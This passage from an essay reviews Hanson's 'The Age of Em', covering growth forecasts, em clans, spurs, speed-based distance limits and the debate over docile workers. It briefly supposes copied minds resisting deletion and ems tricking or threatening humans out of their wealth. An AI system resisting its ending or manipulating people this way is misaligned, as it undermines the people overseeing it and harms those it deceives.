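Hanson's historical reply shows that growth can jump, but the Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, which gave people time to clear obstacles one by one. If the economy doubled every month, there would be only weeks to clear them. That is less of a problem for politics and planning than Caplan suggests, because an em running at 1,000 times human speed lives about 80 subjective years in a month and could use that time to negotiate permits. The bigger problem is mining, shipping and construction, which faster thinking does not speed up as much.

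Caplan went further in a short summary on Econlib, writing that the world economy would never double even annually. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year. Binder's calculation supports Yudkowsky if machines can do all the work cheaply. But even Binder's fastest case takes about nine months, which supports Caplan's doubts about monthly doubling with present production methods. Odds of one in a million are still far too confident, because they leave almost no room for better methods.

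### Recent forecasts for AI

Forecasts of growth from other kinds of AI are just as divided. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists estimates that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth (Goldman Sachs) or 2.8 points (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek). Binder thinks such forecasts implicitly assume that AI will not fully automate the economy. At the other extreme, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labor could ultimately double in days or weeks. It describes a progression from people working under AI direction to robot factories and then to nanotechnology, machinery that builds things on a very small scale. The final doubling time is close to Hanson's figure, but it depends on technology that doesn't yet exist.

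Research may not deliver such technology quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that research productivity is falling sharply, which weakens forecasts that assume each round of discoveries will speed up the next. Economists who disagree reply that growth can still explode if the returns to research fall slowly enough. This dispute matters less for Hanson's factory argument, where growth comes mostly from making more workers and machines. His argument would need innovation mainly to shorten the replication time from about a year to a few weeks.

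Another doubt is who would buy all the output. One of Binder's readers asked who would be buying a car every other day. Woolsey asked Hanson a similar question in 2016, and Hanson answered that an em economy would mostly produce what ems need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Competition could keep owners investing in these things. In Binder's example, two equal countries can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

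Even with full automation, the boom would take time to start. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder points out that the US economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal for maximum growth, and finds that shifting production would take several years. Hanson expected a quicker change. In his IEEE Spectrum article, output starts to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

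Today's growth of about 3% a year shows no sign of such a departure, but we would not expect to see one far in advance. In the 1998 paper's illustration of a jump to doubling every 2.3 weeks, the growth rate rises by only 6% in the first noticeable year, equivalent today to a rise from 3% to about 3.2%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

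## Em clans and society, and how far they can be predicted

Today a good accountant can find work even though better ones exist, because the better ones can only do so much work. If the best accountant were an em, its copies could fill every accounting job, and a rival that did 5% less work on the same hardware would get none. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one original human. In an economy of a trillion ems, 1,000 clans would average a billion members each. But in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he told Horgan that most ems would descend from "a few hundred humans".

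The originals would be unusual people. Hanson compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. He uses research on productive workers to predict that they would tend to be smart, conscientious, married, religious and at their best in the morning.

### Clans and teams

Members of a clan share a personality and every memory from before they split. Hanson expects them to trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do, and he bases much of his account of em society on that trust. A clan could raise money, accept liability for its members, negotiate their pay and do their shopping. Its members would also share a reputation, so an employer who had hired ten thousand copies of one em would know a lot about the next, and each copy would have reason to stop the others from cheating. A young em could get advice from older copies in the same job, and see from their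 lives how its own would probably go.

Hanson thinks this loyalty would make nepotism a bigger problem than it is among human families, and that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities. He also expects clans to discourage open disagreement, because copies who argue with each other start to feel like different people.

Employers would often copy whole teams, because a copied team keeps its friendships and its skill at working together. A firm that copied only one member would lose much of that skill. When many employers want the same work, Hanson expects team members to start together, socialize mostly with each other, and end or retire together. In specialized work, colleagues would come and go more independently.

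### Spurs, retirement and deletion

Hanson expects spurs to do most em work. A spur is a copy that an em makes at the start of the workday and gives a task, which often takes about one subjective hour. The spur then ends or retires. He estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, probably because spurs don't need time off. An em that works twelve hours of each subjective day still needs hardware for the other twelve, but a spur copied from a rested em runs only while it works. But the original learns nothing from the task. In the comments under Caplan's June 2016 review, Hanson wrote that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers, so spurs could not do everything.

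Spurs would also make new kinds of agreement possible. Suppose one em wants another to accept a deal but can't reveal the confidential facts that justify it. Each sends a spur into a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a safe. The first spur explains everything to the second, and only a yes or a no leaves the safe. Police spurs could also search private records and report only the crimes they found.

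Hanson expects longer-lived ems to retire within a few subjective centuries, when their minds become too inflexible to compete with younger ones. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so an em that had worked at 1,000 times human speed could retire at human speed for a thousandth of the cost per calendar day, though each subjective year would cost about the same. Running slowly gives a retiree's savings more calendar time to grow during each subjective year, but it also gives em civilization more time to collapse. If the em era lasted two calendar years, a retiree at human speed would experience only two subjective years of it.

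Hanson considers the end of a spur a small loss because the em it was copied from carries on with almost all the same memories. He expects ems to see it as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, not as dying. Ronald Bailey, in his Reason review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, questioned Hanson's claim that deleting a copy a few hours old "could usually be seen as a rather small loss". Bailey thought deletion could cause serious conflict, since every spur would be a fully aware copy with its own identity. But he accepted that a spur with only enough energy and computing time for its task could do little to resist.

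Competition supports Hanson's prediction about how spurs would behave. A clan whose spurs sabotaged their work or begged for more time would lose business, so most of the remaining ems would accept ending. But this doesn't settle whether ending a spur wrongs it, because even if the clan loses only an hour of memories, the spur loses whatever it would have gone on to do.

Hanson says little about rights in the book. He notes that many different laws could govern copying, but sets the question aside because his forecasts mainly require employers to create ems for jobs worth a few times the hardware cost. Seth Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review in *Futures*, complained that the book never considers in any detail whether creating ems would be good, yet proposes subsidies to speed their arrival. Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that he had tried not to take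 much of a position, since so many others were eager to, and that a section near the end neutrally reviews ways to judge the em world. He was less reserved in 2011, when, according to the episode description in *EconTalk Archives, 2011*, he argued "for the virtues of such a world". Baum is right about the subsidies. People might want a smoother transition whatever they think of the em world, but paying to speed it up makes sense only if they think that world would be good.

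### Speed, status and distance

Hanson expects em speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, with most working ems at around speed 1,000. Managers would run faster so they could coordinate more work. A manager at speed 8,000 would have eight subjective hours to plan for every hour a worker at speed 1,000 experienced. High speed would therefore go with money and authority, and Hanson thinks the speed levels would become a class system.

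Speed also limits how far apart ems can live. Meetings in virtual reality work well when the signal delay is shorter than the participants' reaction time, and that time shrinks in proportion to speed. Since a signal has to travel there and back,

maximum distance = (signal speed × human reaction time) ÷ (2 × em speed).

If a human reacts in 0.1 seconds, an em running 1,000 times as fast reacts in 0.0001 seconds. Light travels 30 km in that time, or 15 km each way, which is the distance Hanson gives. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, which would reduce the limit to 10 km.

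| Em speed | Subjective time in one calendar day | Maximum distance for a natural conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 15 km |
| 8,000 | 22 years | 1.9 km |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 15 m |

Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few large, dense cities. Traffic, which limits the size of cities today, would matter much less because ems could meet without moving. Goods would still have to move, and a one-hour delivery across town would feel like six weeks to an em running at 1,000 times human speed, so he expects production to be very local.

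Baum found some of this reasoning strained. The book cites a press article about Amazon's large data centers to support its claim that ems would gain from living in cities, but Baum pointed out that large data centers don't imply large em cities. Hanson answered that economists understand why activity clusters, and that most of those reasons would still apply while congestion fell. Signal delay supports him better than the Amazon article does, because it follows from the speed of light. But it shows only that fast ems who talk constantly would live near each other. If they talked mainly to their own teams, many small clusters would work as well as one huge city.

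An era of one or two calendar years could also contain a lot of history, because ems at speed 1,000 would experience it as one or two thousand years. Hanson bases the calendar length on earlier eras, each of which grew faster than the last but contained a similar total number of people. Growth would seem slow to these ems even if the economy doubled every month, since they would experience about 83 years between doublings, compared with Hanson's figure of about 15 years for today's economy. Ems would therefore have time to develop laws and customs.

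### Would employers choose docile workers?

Hanson often argues by analogy that ems should behave as humans do because they are copies of humans. Caplan objected that this fails if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. He asked why they wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", the most robot-like people available. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he argued that docile slaves would be more profitable because owners needn't spend anything on frightening them into compliance. Caplan (2016) compared the process to breeding farm animals. He later clarified that he expected a large majority of ems, but not all, to be effectively slaves with little human personality.

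On Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hardworking than people today, but he noted that workers have differed in these ways before. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet they were similar enough to modern people for analogies to be useful.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book on his blog, expected employers to go further and use drugs and brain changes to remove every thought unrelated to the task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this would make ems less productive. He wrote that workers who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind can find hidden problems, and that people who build relationships at work often outcompete those who only do their immediate tasks.

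In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson then reviewed research on hiring and on historical slavery, and found little emphasis on docility in either. Psychologists group docility with passivity. Passive people tend to be more agreeable, which helps in most jobs, but also more neurotic, which hurts. Buyers in the American South paid extra for slaves with artisan skills. They also paid extra for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which is close to the quality Caplan has in mind.

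Hanson also argued that the first scans would destroy the brains of successful volunteers, who would not agree if they expected to become slaves. *Caplan Debate Status* adds that the only alternative was to kill people against their will. The need for volunteers offers limited protection because, as Hanson admitted in his review of the slavery research, if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job where slavery was profitable.

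His evidence favors human-like ems in complex jobs, but it comes from employers who could not copy their workers. An owner could train both docile and independent-minded ems for the same job and keep whichever earned more. Nobody knows which kind would earn more in law or software.

### Forecasting from one premise

Hanson builds his baseline scenario by working out what standard theory implies if ems are cheap, then using those conclusions as assumptions for the next questions. When theory doesn't determine a number, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation.

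Hanson defends the method by arguing that past forecasters foresaw, at least dimly, the social effects of disruptive technologies, and that futurists with technical training underrate what social scientists know. Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, agreed that social scientists should pay more attention to the future, but noted that all evidence about how societies behave comes from the past. He thought the book showed what social science could contribute, even if its details were "(amply) debatable".

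Theories built on past evidence may stop working when conditions change enough. Caplan criticized the growth forecast on these grounds, accusing Hanson of mechanically applying a standard model to a situation it was never designed to handle. Roberts raised a related doubt in the 2011 interview when he warned of "complicated secondary effects" (quoted in *Roberts On Robots*). Hanson answered that wages would still probably fall. That is reasonable for a single price, where theory at least gives the direction of the main effect. Roberts's warning is a stronger objection to forecasts of clan politics or em marriage, which depend almost entirely on secondary effects.

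Baum wrote that different authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topic, and the fate of human property is an example. Hanson hopes that humans would live as comfortable retirees. Baum thinks that cleverer ems would trick or threaten humans out of their wealth, leaving them to die out or barely scrape by. On Bet On It, Caplan expected humans to own everything, including the ems.

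Baum also saw Hanson's personal tastes in the book's discussion of prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for years. In these markets, people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson replied that futurists routinely imagine better machines but no better institutions, and that a more competitive world should adopt both. An essay in Washington Monthly questions the assumption behind this reply. It argues that when firms in real markets become more alike, politics and a preference for similar people may explain the change at least as well as the discovery of what works best. The essay favors identifying the forces that limit possible futures over making specific predictions like Hanson's.

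### How uncertainty multiplies

The forecast that clans would dominate em politics depends on a series of inferences. The table shows the chance that all the inferences up to each step are correct, assuming each has a 90% or an 80% chance of being correct if the earlier ones are. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

| Step | 90% per step | 80% per step |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 people supply most ems | 90% | 80% |
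| The copies keep human personalities and loyalties | 81% | 64% |
| Copies of the same person trust each other most | 73% | 51% |
| The law lets clans own property and make contracts | 66% | 41% |
| Clans turn their wealth into political power | 59% | 33% |

Someone who is right four times out of five at each step would get the whole chain right only a third of the time. If any step is wrong, clans might still gain power in some other way, but this argument would not show that they will.

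Many of the book's forecasts also share a step, so one mistake could make them all wrong. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan judged their claims about 80% wrong. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of Caplan's 23 comments as misreadings or not real judgments. He counted disagreement in 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, and if those were not counted as disagreements, the figure would be 31%. These percentages measure one critic's opinion, not the accuracy of the forecasts, but they show how much depends on the second step in the table. Caplan wrote that the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard theory answers that question. The 15 km limit depends much less on this step, since docile ems at speed 1,000 would face the same signal delays as any others.
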